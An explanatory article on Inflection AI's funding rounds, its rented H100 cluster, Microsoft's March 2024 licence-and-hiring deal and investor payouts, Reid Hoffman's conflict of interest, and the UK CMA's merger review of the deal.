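# Who backed Inflection AI and how the Microsoft deal repaid them

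## The investors, the June 2023 round and the computing cluster it paid for

Inflection AI is an artificial intelligence company based in Palo Alto, California, best known for its chatbot, Pi. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded it in March 2022. By the end of June 2023 it had raised about $1.5 billion, most of it in a single round that month. In March 2024 Microsoft, already an investor, hired nearly all of Inflection's staff and paid to license its technology without buying the company. Inflection put the proceeds towards repaying its backers, according to the news summary *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*.

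Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and Simonyan was a researcher there. Hoffman co-founded the professional network LinkedIn and was a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm. Suleyman joined Greylock when he left Google in 2022, and the firm incubated Inflection, as Shin and Kahn reported in *Bill Gates, along with Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, just minted another A.I. unicorn* (2023). Suleyman became chief executive, Simonyan chief scientist and Hoffman a board member. They set up Inflection as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

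Inflection released Pi as a free chatbot in May 2023. Suleyman told Shin and Kahn that he wanted an empathetic listener and good conversationalist, and Pi did not write code or research reports as rival chatbots did. Pi ran on a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that developers use to build products such as chatbots. A developer first trains the model on a vast body of text, then adjusts it with smaller, chosen datasets to give it a particular manner or skill. Each reply to a user takes further computation. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the United Kingdom, counted computing power among the most significant costs of the business in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft told the regulator it believed that Inflection had not yet made money from its products, so investors were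 paying for the computers.

### The first $225 million

Inflection AI (2023) announced on 29 June 2023 that it had raised another $1.3 billion, bringing its total to $1.525 billion. The other $225 million came from the company's first round, which Inflection dated to early 2022. Fortune (2023) dated that round to May 2022, when Inflection was still working in secret, and called it a "seed round", the usual name for the first small investment in a new company.

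Ten investors took part in that first round. Four were companies: Microsoft and the investment firms Greylock, Horizons Ventures and Dragoneer. The other six were Hoffman, Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt, former Meta chief technology officer Mike Schroepfer, DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis and the musician Will.i.am. Hassabis was an unusual investor because DeepMind belonged to Google, a competitor of Inflection.

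According to VentureBeat, the Financial Times reported in March 2023 that Suleyman and Hoffman were looking for up to $675 million. They had no product on the market yet. Three months later, their second round raised nearly twice that sum. Fortune (2023) ranked it as the second-biggest generative AI deal of the year so far, ahead of Anthropic's. A few companies were raising large sums even though the number of AI deals had fallen 28% from the year before, by a PitchBook count cited in the same article.

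### The five named backers

Inflection described the June 2023 round as "led by" Microsoft, Hoffman, Gates, Schmidt and Nvidia. That wording leaves open whether anyone else joined, and Inflection did not publish how much each of the five put in. All of them except Nvidia, a new investor, had also invested in 2022.

Microsoft had the most complicated position of the investors because it was also the main backer of a competitor, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It had bought into both of Inflection's rounds, and the CMA found that it had also given Inflection a line of credit, a standing agreement to lend up to a set amount. The regulator removed the amount and purpose of the loan from the published decision. DailyAI's *Inflection AI raises $1.3 billion just 2 months after releasing its chatbot* (2023) described Microsoft as Inflection's cloud computing partner, and Suleyman called Microsoft "our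 anchor". Microsoft's *Annual Report 2023* mentioned Inflection, along with Nvidia and the start-up Adept, in a passage about the company's AI infrastructure. Microsoft had been OpenAI's partner since 2019 and had invested billions of dollars in it, much more than in Inflection. It was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and used OpenAI's models in its own products, including a chatbot.

Nvidia designs the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that was the standard chip for training large AI models in 2023. GPUs carry out many simple calculations at once. Inflection's plan for the new money centred on H100s, so Nvidia was investing in a company that was about to spend heavily on Nvidia's own product. VentureBeat noted at the time that Nvidia, the only new investor, had also helped to build Inflection's existing computers. Nvidia's shares had already risen about 180% that year, partly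 because of demand for its AI chips, according to Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Raises $1.3 Billion From Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates and Nvidia* (2023).

Shin and Kahn quoted Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, as arguing at a San Francisco event in May 2023 that whichever company won the market for personal AI agents would make search engines, office software and Amazon unnecessary. Pi was far from replacing those products, but Inflection said it meant to build a personal agent. Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, invested in 2022 and again in 2023, and is not known to have been Inflection's supplier, lender or director.

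Hoffman had ties to nearly every party. He co-founded Inflection, sat on its board and invested his own money in both rounds. He was also a partner at Greylock, another Inflection shareholder. He had been a Microsoft director since 2017, according to the company's 2023 proxy statement to shareholders, and Shin and Kahn add that he was an early backer of OpenAI. Microsoft's board nonetheless classed him as an independent director in 2023 and 2024, based on his relationship with Microsoft under the company's guidelines and the stock exchange's rules.

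His case is also the only one in which a filing gives some idea of ownership. In its 2024 proxy statement, *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting*, Microsoft disclosed that in March 2024 Greylock's entities held less than 10% of Inflection, and that Reprogrammed Interchange, a company whose shares Hoffman may be deemed to own, also held less than 10%, so together they held less than a fifth. These upper limits apply to a single date and can't be converted into dollar amounts, because a founder's initial shares cost far less than shares sold in a later round.

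Microsoft added that Hoffman took no part in the board meetings that reviewed and approved its March 2024 agreement with Inflection. It made no similar statement about its earlier investments in the company. In the section of its 2023 proxy statement on dealings with companies connected to directors, Microsoft listed no transaction with Inflection, and in the 2024 section it listed only the licence. The disclosure rules may explain this, since they depend on whether the director has a material interest and on the year in which a payment falls (Inflection announced the round one day before Microsoft's financial year ended). These filings do not show what Microsoft paid for its Inflection shares.

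### What the money bought and on what terms

Bloomberg reported that the round valued Inflection at $4 billion, citing an anonymous person familiar with the matter. Other outlets printed the same number, some also citing an unnamed source, but Inflection's announcement contains no valuation. The figure is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the $1.3 billion, which the company stated itself.

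The reports also leave out whether the $4 billion valuation included the new money, which affects the size of the investors' stake. If it did, $1.3 billion bought 32.5% of the company. If it didn't, the company was worth $5.3 billion after the investment, and the same sum bought about 24.5%. Both percentages assume that the whole $1.3 billion went into shares.

Reuters reported that the investment was a mix of cash and cloud credit, according to DailyAI, and Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn* described the terms in the same way. Cloud credit is a prepaid right to use a provider's computers up to a stated value, so a start-up cannot pay salaries with it or spend it at a competing provider. Bloomberg noted that Inflection did not disclose the split. Microsoft is the obvious candidate for having supplied the credit because it was Inflection's cloud partner,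 but no public account of the round confirms this. The split affects how much the backers risked, because a dollar of credit costs the provider less than a dollar to honour, at least when it has idle computers.

Suleyman called the June 2023 investment "a very traditional round" in remarks that DailyAI quoted. He said that no intellectual property had changed hands, that Inflection could work with whichever partners it liked, and that there were "no real restrictions". He may well have been right about the shares, and nothing in the CMA's published decision contradicts him. But the CMA recorded that in March 2024 Microsoft amended its existing line of credit to Inflection to remove limits on how the company could use the funds. The decision does not date the original loan, so it may have come after Suleyman spoke. If the loan already existed in June 2023, his statement could apply only to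 the investment, not to the debt. Credits are also a form of restriction, since they tie the spending to one supplier.

### The cluster

Inflection said the money would support its work on Pi. In the same announcement, it described a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips that it was building with Nvidia and CoreWeave. A cluster is a large number of chips wired together to work on one model at once. During training, each chip does part of the work and must keep exchanging results with the others, so a slow network leaves expensive chips idle.

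Nvidia supplied the cluster's chips and high-speed networking equipment, and helped to tune the system. CoreWeave, a cloud provider that specialises in GPUs, ran the machines. Inflection commissioned the cluster, helped to develop and tune it, and trained its models on it. CoreWeave's *MLPerf Results* reports that the part then running had more than 40,000 cables and 500 miles of fibre.

Whether Inflection owned the chips is less clear than its language suggested. It wrote of "our cluster", and Shin and Kahn took the announcement to mean that Inflection would use the money to build a supercomputer. CoreWeave, however, called the machine a "CoreWeave H100 Cloud Supercomputer", built for Inflection and in use by it. Nvidia described it as commercially available, co-developed by Inflection and operated by CoreWeave. Those are descriptions of a rented service, and renting is the better reading.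 The contract itself is not public, and the CMA removed most of its own account of the arrangement. (It did leave in that Microsoft acquired access to Inflection's computing clusters as part of the March 2024 deal.)

Only a fraction of the planned cluster was working when Inflection announced the round. Two days earlier, in *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023), the company said the cluster had more than 3,500 H100s and that it planned to expand it dramatically over the next few months. Nvidia gave the exact count as 3,584, about 16% of the planned 22,000. On 27 June Inflection said it was building "one of the largest" computing clusters in the world, and on 29 June it said it was building "the largest AI cluster in the world". For comparison, VentureBeat cited a cluster of 16,000 GPUs that Meta had announced in May. The June 2023 statements don't establish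 whether Inflection ever finished the full cluster.

The performance figures call for the same caution. Inflection put the cluster at 22 exaFLOPS, or 22 billion billion calculations per second, using numbers stored in 16 bits, a fairly coarse format that suits AI training. That is one million billion per second for each of 22,000 chips, and it was a projection because five-sixths of the chips were still to come. Suleyman said that the cluster would offer about three times the computing power used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and separately that it would let Inflection train models at least ten times larger than GPT-4. The first comparison is loose because it sets the cluster's calculations per second against the total computation used in a training run. The size of the models Inflection could train depended on how many weeks it was willing to run the cluster.

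The one real measurement of the cluster came in June 2023 from MLPerf, a set of standard tests for comparing the speed of AI hardware. That round included a new test based on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). CoreWeave and Nvidia made a joint submission, and Inflection donated time on its cluster. The 3,584 chips finished the test in 10.9 minutes, according to Nvidia's technical account. The test covers only a small part of the work of training GPT-3, so training the whole model would take much longer. CoreWeave advertised the result as more than 29 times faster than the nearest competitor, though part of that lead came from using more chips. The record for scale was soon broken, when Nvidia used 10,752 H100s in a later round that it described in *Acing the Test*.

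The result shows that a sixth of the planned cluster existed and worked well. CoreWeave and Nvidia both said that Inflection had also trained the model behind Pi on these machines, and Inflection identified that model as Inflection-1. In the company's own tests, Inflection-1 beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, though Shin and Kahn noted that it still trailed GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. The June 2023 statements predate Inflection's later models, Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5, so they are evidence only for Inflection-1.

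### What the chips were worth and who was paid

At an assumed price of roughly $30,000 per H100, the full cluster's 22,000 chips would cost $660 million, about half of the June 2023 round. The 3,584 chips already running would cost about $108 million. Large buyers negotiate their own prices, and these totals leave out servers, cables, buildings and electricity. If Inflection was renting, CoreWeave rather than Inflection would have had to spend roughly $660 million on the chips, which it would then recover in rent over a period of years.

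The money could still return to Nvidia. In a hypothetical case, Nvidia invests $100 million in Inflection, which spends it all on rent to CoreWeave. If CoreWeave then uses $60 million of that rent to pay for H100s, Nvidia records $60 million in sales and still owns its shares in Inflection. Money from Gates, Schmidt or Hoffman could become Nvidia revenue in the same way. If chip sales for the completed cluster came to the estimated $660 million, Nvidia would have had to provide more than half of the June 2023 round for its investment to exceed those sales. Its profit on the chips would be less than $660 million because they cost money to make.

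Cash from Microsoft would return to the company more directly, as cloud revenue, if Inflection spent it on Microsoft's cloud. With cloud credit, Microsoft would pay no cash and would provide computing time in exchange for shares. Inflection could not pay CoreWeave with that credit, however, so the cluster probably depended on the cash part of the round.

Nvidia was funding its own customer, which can make demand look stronger than it is, but it could very likely have sold the same H100s to somebody else in 2023. CoreWeave called the lack of computing infrastructure the industry's most pressing problem, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Nvidia gained a stake in a prominent customer and a good benchmark result. The other investors were more exposed. Because Inflection rented its computing, it would have no hardware to sell if Pi failed to earn money, and their chances of recovering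 anything would depend on what someone would pay for its models and staff.

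## What Microsoft paid in March 2024 and how the money reached investors

Nine months after the June 2023 round, Microsoft paid for both. Its talks with Suleyman had apparently gone on for months, according to a Bloomberg report that Fortune cited on the day of the announcement. The CMA's decision redacts the dates of the negotiations but cites a letter of intent dated 1 March 2024 and papers for Microsoft's board dated 12 March. Microsoft announced the hiring on 19 March, a day after its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about it.

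### The five agreements

The CMA listed five March 2024 agreements:

- Microsoft offered jobs to all of Inflection's employees, of whom there were about 70, and nearly all of them accepted. Suleyman became chief executive of a new consumer division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.
- Inflection gave Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property as it stood on the day of the agreement. "Non-exclusive" means that Inflection could go on using the technology and license it to others.
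- Inflection and its equity holders, in return for a payment, waived any claims against Microsoft over the soliciting and hiring of the staff.
- Microsoft increased its existing line of credit to Inflection and lifted limits on how Inflection could spend the money.
- Microsoft promised Inflection engineering support for a transition period, from a team made up of the people it had just hired.

The CMA found that the waiver was a "condition precedent", so Microsoft's job offers and the other contracts depended on it. A company that loses nearly all its staff to one employer may sue that employer, for example for inducing people to break their contracts or for using its trade secrets. Its shareholders also have a motive to sue, because they are left owning a company without a team. Suing Microsoft would have been awkward because it was already Inflection's shareholder and lender.

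The investors therefore had something to sell. Microsoft could not hire safely until they gave up their claims, and they did so before anyone knew how Inflection would fare without its founders. This may well be why they came out ahead even though Inflection had lost its team. The CMA redacted some of the waiver's terms, and it is unclear whether every shareholder signed.

Microsoft had no guarantee of getting the whole team. It told the CMA that no employee's offer depended on anyone else accepting, that it had set no minimum number of acceptances, and that some people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. The letter of intent contained commitments aimed at keeping the team together, but the CMA blacked them out.

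### The price

The CMA also blacked out every sum, so the figures come from the press. The news site The Information, citing a person involved in the deal, reported that Microsoft had agreed to pay about $650 million, mostly for the licence. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million*, also citing an unnamed source, split the total into $620 million for the licence and around $30 million for the waiver. Hu and Varghese's *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* described the payment as cash.

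The $620 million figure is the best supported of these. Fast Company's *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* reported that both companies had confirmed it, although both declined to comment on the record. Fast Company put the waiver at $33 million, for a total of $653 million. The difference between $30 million and $33 million is probably due to rounding.

There was also the line of credit, which The Information put at $140 million in a passage quoted in Siegler's *This is Expensive Coffee*. The Information reported that the credit was meant to help Inflection fund its operations and pay for Microsoft services. It's unclear whether $140 million was the limit before or after the increase. Either way, it was a loan, so it shouldn't count as part of the price unless Inflection fails to repay it.

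Fast Company's estimate of more than $1 billion came from one anonymous source with direct knowledge of the deal, who added the pay of the hired staff to the two fees. That estimate is right only if the pay packages are worth at least $347 million. The CMA saw a total for the job offers in Microsoft's internal papers but blacked it out. Suleyman's package consists of salary, bonuses and Microsoft shares that he receives over ten years, so its value depends on his performance and Microsoft's share price.

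A Microsoft source told Fast Company that Suleyman's pay package partly reflected how much of Inflection he owned. Pay usually rewards future work and isn't part of a company's price, but Microsoft may in effect have compensated Suleyman for his Inflection shares through his new job and the other shareholders through Inflection.

### Whether the investors' returns add up

Inflection told its investors that they would get back all their money and more, The Information reported in an earlier article. The terms emerged as return multiples, meaning what an investor gets back divided by what they put in. Investors in the first round were to get 1.5 times their money and investors in the June 2023 round 1.1 times. The Information and Fast Company both reported this split from unnamed sources, who may be the same person. (Fast Company also wrote, in a looser passage, that existing shareholders in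 general would get 1.5.)

These gains are modest for venture capital. The June 2023 investors would earn 10% in nine months and the earlier ones 50% in about two years. But the total payout would be far more than Microsoft paid.

| | Invested | Return multiple | Implied payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round (2022) | $225 million | 1.5 | $338 million |
| June 2023 round | $1,300 million | 1.1 | $1,430 million |
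| Both rounds | $1,525 million | | $1,768 million |
| Microsoft's licence and waiver payments | | | $650–653 million |

The shortfall is about $1.1 billion. It is harder to explain given an internal document that Fast Company saw, in which Inflection expected to spend only $380 million buying back its shareholders' equity. That would leave $273 million of Microsoft's money for other purposes, presumably including running the company.

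Paying the first-round investors 1.5 times their money would take $338 million of the $380 million, leaving $42 million, or about 3% of what the June 2023 investors were due. Hu and Varghese's source said that Inflection was using the licence fee to pay Greylock, Dragoneer and some other investors 1.5 times what they had invested, and Greylock and Dragoneer both took part in the first round. If the source is right, the licence fee mainly bought out the early investors, and nearly all of the money for the later ones had to come from somewhere else.

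Unspent cash is the most obvious source of money to cover the shortfall. The Information wrote that Inflection had probably not spent much of its capital and could use it to repay investors, but gave no bank balance. Cash could have covered the whole shortfall only if Inflection had spent no more than about $410 million of the $1.525 billion it had raised since 2022 and had given investors all the rest. That seems unlikely, because the company was paying for a very large cluster. Siegler noted reports that Inflection had been looking for new money before the deal, which suggests it was spending quickly, although he too thought it still had a good deal of cash.

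Part of the June 2023 round was reportedly cloud credit, which would also narrow the gap. Inflection could have given up any unused credit instead of repaying it in cash, though no published account of the payout mentions a cancellation.

Microsoft might also have taken nothing for its own shares, since it would have been paying itself. This is conjecture, and it can't explain much of the shortfall, because The Information reported that the vast majority of the funding in the two rounds came from other investors. If Microsoft had put $300 million into the June 2023 round, all of it as credit, and asked for nothing back, the total due would have fallen by $330 million, and Inflection would still have needed about $785 million beyond what Microsoft paid it.

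The remaining possibility is that some investors kept shares, whose value counted toward the promised return of 1.1 times their investment. Fast Company implied that investors still had a stake when it wrote that the new Inflection offered far less upside than the old one. But it also called the return guaranteed, which would be odd if the return depended on the price of shares in a private company.

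Only the $380 million buyback comes from a company document, which gave it as a forecast. Press reports mention credit in the round and unspent cash but give no amounts. The June 2023 investors most likely got back mostly their own unused money, in cash or cancelled credit, plus a top-up. No public record shows what Gates, Schmidt, Nvidia or any other backer received.

### Hoffman's two boards

If the reported terms are right, some of Microsoft's money went to one of its own directors, since Hoffman was due a return on his own investment and Greylock stood to get 1.5 times what it had put in. On the day of the announcement, Hoffman wrote on LinkedIn that "all of Inflection's investors will have a good outcome today" and that he expected "good future upside". The first statement fairly described the terms that leaked two days later, but the second was a forecast, and Hoffman had an interest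 in keeping investors calm.

Fortune immediately raised Hoffman's conflict of interest. He was a director of both Microsoft and Inflection, and he stayed on Inflection's board after the deal. A higher fee was good for him as an Inflection shareholder but bad for Microsoft, to which he owed a duty as a director. He would surely have had to recuse himself if Microsoft had bought Inflection outright. The deal was not formally an acquisition, but it removed a competitor to Microsoft's own chatbot. Microsoft later said that he took no part in its board's review, which answers much of the concern, but only on Microsoft's side. It did not say what part, if any, he played in Inflection's decision to accept.

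Microsoft explained in its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024) that its Audit Committee approves a related-party transaction only if the terms are fair to Microsoft and as good as it could get from an unrelated party. A related-party transaction is one worth more than $120,000 in which a director, among others, has a material interest. Microsoft disclosed the conflict in the proxy statement but did not give a price for the Inflection licence or say whether the committee had applied this test. Its accounts for the year to June 2024 used almost identical wording and also omitted the price.

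The National Legal and Policy Center, an activist shareholder group, has urged Microsoft's shareholders to vote against Hoffman because of what it sees as a pattern of conflicts of interest. Its main complaint in *Does Reid Hoffman Have an Undisclosed Conflict of Interest* concerns Anthropic, another AI company in which Greylock has invested. The group is milder about Inflection. It counted at least six filings in which Microsoft repeated its disclosure about Inflection, and argued that Microsoft should have met the same standard for Anthropic.

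Few shareholders followed the NLPC's advice. Hoffman won re-election in 2025 with 99.07% of the vote, according to Microsoft (2025). In June 2026 he announced that he would leave the board to focus on Manas, a drug-discovery start-up, according to Bloomberg's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft’s Board* (2026). Microsoft said that he was not leaving over any disagreement and would stay until the annual meeting, Kachwala reported for Reuters. The meeting is scheduled for 8 December 2026, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026).

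### Whether the licence was worth $620 million

Siegler, a technology blogger, called the arrangement a "charade". He doubted that Microsoft would get much from Inflection's models and thought it would have hired the staff without licensing them if it could have got away with it. Fortune wrote that the technology was probably worth less because key members of the team had left. Both views are partly supported by the CMA's finding that intellectual property in this field is unlikely to keep its competitive value unless an expert team continues to develop it.

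Microsoft has conceded a good part of this. It told the CMA that it took the licence so that the people it hired could use what they knew without risking litigation. A Microsoft source gave The Information a similar reason, and added that the licence would protect Microsoft from lawsuits by Inflection's investors even if it never used the software. Microsoft also told the CMA that it already had its Copilot chatbot, so it had no interest in a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark, and that buying all of Inflection would have brought no material synergies. The CMA thought that Microsoft's internal documents supported its stated reasons "to an extent", but some of them pointed to additional motives, which the CMA blacked out.

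$620 million looks like far too much for a non-exclusive right to sell another company's model, and Microsoft barely argued otherwise. It is easier to defend as a price for the team and for freedom from lawsuits. The two payments came to about $9 million for each of Inflection's roughly 70 employees, before their new salaries, and to about a sixth of the $4 billion at which investors had reportedly valued the company. The waiver makes it plausible that the parties started from what the investors would accept and worked back to a licence fee, but this is not on record.

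Siegler hinted at another explanation when he called it a "strange coincidence" that Microsoft's payment nearly matched the estimated $660 million cost of the full cluster's chips. The match very likely is a coincidence, given the doubts about whether Inflection owned the chips or ever had all of them.

### The cluster and the company since March 2024

With most of its staff gone, Inflection had more computing power than it needed. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that the company was trying to offload some of its capacity and wanted a partial refund from CoreWeave. A refund makes sense if Inflection had paid ahead for a service, so the request is further evidence that it rented the chips rather than owned them. It is not publicly known whether CoreWeave gave the refund.

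Microsoft took over some of the capacity by acquiring computing clusters in the deal. The CMA recorded the acquisition but redacted the clusters' size and Microsoft's reason for wanting them. It treated the clusters as part of the transaction's overall effect, but did not need them to conclude that the deal came under its merger powers. Microsoft, one of the June 2023 investors, thus ended up with computers that the other investors had helped to pay for. It is not known whether Microsoft paid Inflection for them or took over payments to CoreWeave. Either would have lowered Inflection's bills and left more money for its shareholders.

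Inflection kept its models and Pi, and shifted its focus from consumers to businesses. Sean White, formerly head of research and development at Mozilla, became chief executive on the day of the announcement, and a new management team followed in May 2024. The company planned to sell access to its Inflection-2.5 model through Microsoft's cloud and elsewhere. In August 2024 it said it would let free users export their conversations with Pi and would limit how many messages they could send, to reduce the strain on its chips.

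Inflection AI did not open its service for developers until October 2024, when it admitted people who had been on a waiting list since March. It also offered companies a version called Inflection for Enterprise. By then it was describing itself as "refounded" under White. Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) reported that he was focusing on practical uses in companies and less on pursuing superintelligence, and that Pi's conversational manner was one of the selling points.

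There is little public evidence about how well this has gone, particularly since early 2025. Inflection is private and doesn't have to publish accounts. Any investor who kept shares in March 2024 now owns part of a software supplier that had to rebuild almost its entire staff. As of December 2026, those shares have no public market price that could be used to check Hoffman's forecast.

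## Why the British regulator called the deal a merger and cleared it

The CMA sent Microsoft a request for information on 22 March 2024, three days after Microsoft announced the hiring. The CMA can review completed deals that nobody has notified, and its staff who look for such deals had identified this one. According to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024), the regulator invited comments from 24 April to 9 May, opened a formal inquiry on 16 July and cleared the deal on 4 September. It published the full decision on 24 October. The CMA normally has four months after a deal completes to refer it for an in-depth investigation. In this case the deadline was extended to 20 September, partly by agreement and partly because the parties had failed to comply with formal demands for information.

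The CMA decided that the deal was a "relevant merger situation", the UK legal term for a transaction it has the power to review. It then found no realistic prospect that the deal would substantially lessen competition, so it ended the inquiry at the first phase.

### Whether Microsoft acquired an enterprise

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a merger requires two "enterprises" to cease to be distinct. The Act defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". Microsoft had not bought Inflection AI, Inc., but it could still have acquired an enterprise by taking over some of Inflection's activities.

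In a 2015 case about the ferry operator SeaFrance, the UK Supreme Court distinguished acquiring an enterprise from acquiring "bare assets", to which merger law does not apply. A company acquires bare assets if it buys equipment or hires people it could have found separately on the open market. It acquires an enterprise if the assets already worked together and it can carry on what they were doing. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by acquiring the assets separately, and whether the extra benefit came from their earlier use together at Inflection. For example, a firm that recruits 70 engineers from one employer may get a team with shared projects and working habits on the first day, whereas it would have to build a team if it recruited them from 70 employers.

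Microsoft argued that each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer, which it called a normal part of a free labour market. It contrasted this with a transfer under the UK's TUPE rules, which automatically move employment contracts to whoever takes over a business. The CMA replied that the legal method of moving staff did not decide whether the deal was a merger, because the core of the team had ended up at Microsoft either way.

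Microsoft also argued that it could not have known how many people would come, because it had set no minimum number of acceptances. The CMA thought this proved little, because AI companies compete hard for staff and Microsoft would have wanted individual employees even if their colleagues had stayed. It gave more weight to the fact that the vast majority did move, under contracts that let them keep using what they had learned at Inflection. The waiver that Microsoft bought before making the offers also set the deal apart from ordinary recruitment.

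Microsoft defended the non-exclusive licence as protection against lawsuits. The CMA replied that, whatever the motive, Microsoft now had nearly all of Inflection's people, their know-how and access to its intellectual property. It also pointed to Microsoft's promise of engineering support for Inflection. Inflection still owned its technology, but its new staff needed help from the people who had left. This is probably the strongest evidence for the CMA's view, because it suggests that the working business had moved to Microsoft with the team.

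Pi was harder for the CMA to dismiss. Microsoft argued that Inflection still controlled the chatbot's commercial future because it had kept the product and its users, and on 30 August cited Inflection's latest blog post about Pi as further evidence. Microsoft also argued that Inflection's consumer and business products were inseparable, because Pi demonstrated the technology that business customers were meant to pay for, and that Microsoft had not continued this combined model.

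However, the Act requires only that "part of the activities" be transferred. The CMA found that Microsoft had taken over at least the development of consumer AI products, even if Inflection kept running the existing one. It regarded Inflection's work for business customers before the deal as preliminary and secondary. The CMA's finding seems right, because a chatbot quickly loses its value without a team to develop it.

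Finally, Microsoft argued that the former Inflection staff now worked only on Microsoft's own AI projects, centred on Copilot. The CMA believed they were continuing Inflection's consumer plans under a different brand. It cited papers for Microsoft's board, Suleyman's talk to Inflection staff on 19 March, and planning documents from both companies. But it blacked out nearly every quotation from these sources, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the new work followed the old plans.

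The CMA went further than it needed to when it wrote that the team and its know-how "would be sufficient in itself" to make an enterprise. The decision's summary says only that hiring such a team "may" bring a deal within the CMA's powers. The law firm Weil noted that the CMA's guidance already allowed for this, but that the regulator had not previously considered such a case. Weil called the decision a significant expansion in how the CMA applies its powers, but added that not every movement of staff would count. Microsoft had also taken a licence, as is usual in a reverse acquihire, where a large firm hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. The case therefore did not test whether hiring alone is enough.

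### How the deal passed the 25% test

The CMA also had to show that the deal was large enough to review. The deal failed the test based on the target's UK turnover, which left the share-of-supply test. A deal meets that test if both enterprises supply the same kind of goods or services in the UK, their combined share after the merger is at least 25%, and the deal increases the acquirer's share.

The CMA has wide legal discretion over what to count. It chose UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, the last full month before the deal, using estimates Microsoft supplied from the web-traffic firm SimilarWeb. The published decision gives ranges instead of exact figures.

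| Chatbot | Share of UK web visits, February 2024 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 60–70% |
| Gemini, formerly Bard (Google) | 10–20% |
| Character.ai | 5–10% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 0–5% |
| Pi (Inflection) | 0–5% |
| Nine others | 0–5% each |

Copilot and Pi together had at most 10% of visits, below the 25% the test required. Adding ChatGPT raised the share to 60–70%. On this measure, the deal met the test only because the CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's. The CMA might have found another category in which Copilot and Pi passed 25% without ChatGPT, but it did not propose one.

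Microsoft objected to the data. It had picked the 14 chatbots on what it called an ad hoc, best-efforts basis, and SimilarWeb's figures left out mobile apps and the use of Copilot inside other Microsoft products. The CMA accepted these limits but considered the figures a reasonable proxy. Chatbots missing from the list are unlikely to have changed the result, because they would have needed at least 1.4 times as many visits as all 14 listed chatbots combined to bring the combined share below 25%.

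A better objection was that Microsoft had acquired no share at all. The people it hired did not own or supply a chatbot, and it had not taken over Pi's users and had no plan to. The CMA responded that Pi's popularity just before the deal was the best available estimate of the strength of the business that had moved. This is the most strained step in its reasoning, because it counts visits to a website that stayed with Inflection towards Microsoft's share. But it follows from the earlier finding about the enterprise. Having decided that Microsoft had taken over the development of Pi's successor, the CMA had to measure that activity somehow, and a newly moved team has no market share of its own.

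### Why the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's

Six months later the CMA decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. That decision is consistent with its treatment of ChatGPT in the Inflection case, because the CMA can review an acquisition of control only when it is recent or when control rises from one level to a higher one. UK law recognises three levels of control over a company. The lowest is "material influence", the ability to affect the company's policy. Next is "de facto control", the ability to determine that policy in practice, and the highest is a controlling interest. Any of the three is enough for two enterprises to cease to be distinct.

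In the Inflection case, the CMA treated OpenAI's products as Microsoft's because Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI through its first investment, in 2019. Microsoft acknowledged this influence in a submission to the parallel OpenAI inquiry in May 2024. The CMA could therefore count ChatGPT as a Microsoft product without showing that Microsoft ran OpenAI or that their relationship had recently changed.

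The CMA's OpenAI inquiry, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), did depend on whether Microsoft had recently moved from material influence to de facto control, especially after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. The CMA found that Microsoft had influenced those events but had not driven them. OpenAI had since raised money from other investors and gained more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere. Microsoft still had "a high degree of material influence", but it had held material influence since 2019, and too much time had passed for the CMA to review that acquisition. The CMA had not thought the 2019 investment worth investigating at the time, when OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK.

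Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was too old for the CMA to review, but it still helped bring the much smaller Inflection deal under review. The logic holds, but the result is awkward, because the CMA examined how a chatbot with a tiny share of visits affected competition and never reached that question for Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the market leader. The CMA did say that its lack of power to review the partnership was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

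The CMA may lose the discretion it used under the share-of-supply and material-influence tests to review the Inflection deal. On 20 January 2026 the UK government proposed limiting both tests to fixed factors, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK government consults on major reforms to competition processes* (2026).

### Whether the deal harmed competition

By Weil's count, the CMA investigated five AI partnerships between December 2023 and March 2025, and Inflection's was the only one in which it went on to assess competition. It examined whether the deal might harm competition by removing Inflection as a rival in consumer chatbots or in foundation models. Without a close rival, the merged firm might raise prices, lower quality or slow innovation in either market. The CMA compared the deal with the conditions just before it because nobody had proposed a different comparison, such as one in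 which Inflection would have failed anyway.

Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots in February 2024 and was much smaller than the one in ninth place. Its exact share is secret, but the published ranges put it below about 3.6%. ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.ai took at least 75% of visits between them, and Pi was the smallest of the seven chatbots that came next. Visits to Pi barely grew between January and April, while those to many of its rivals grew materially. (The CMA also collected figures on monthly users, but several important companies were missing and it blacked out what the rest showed.)

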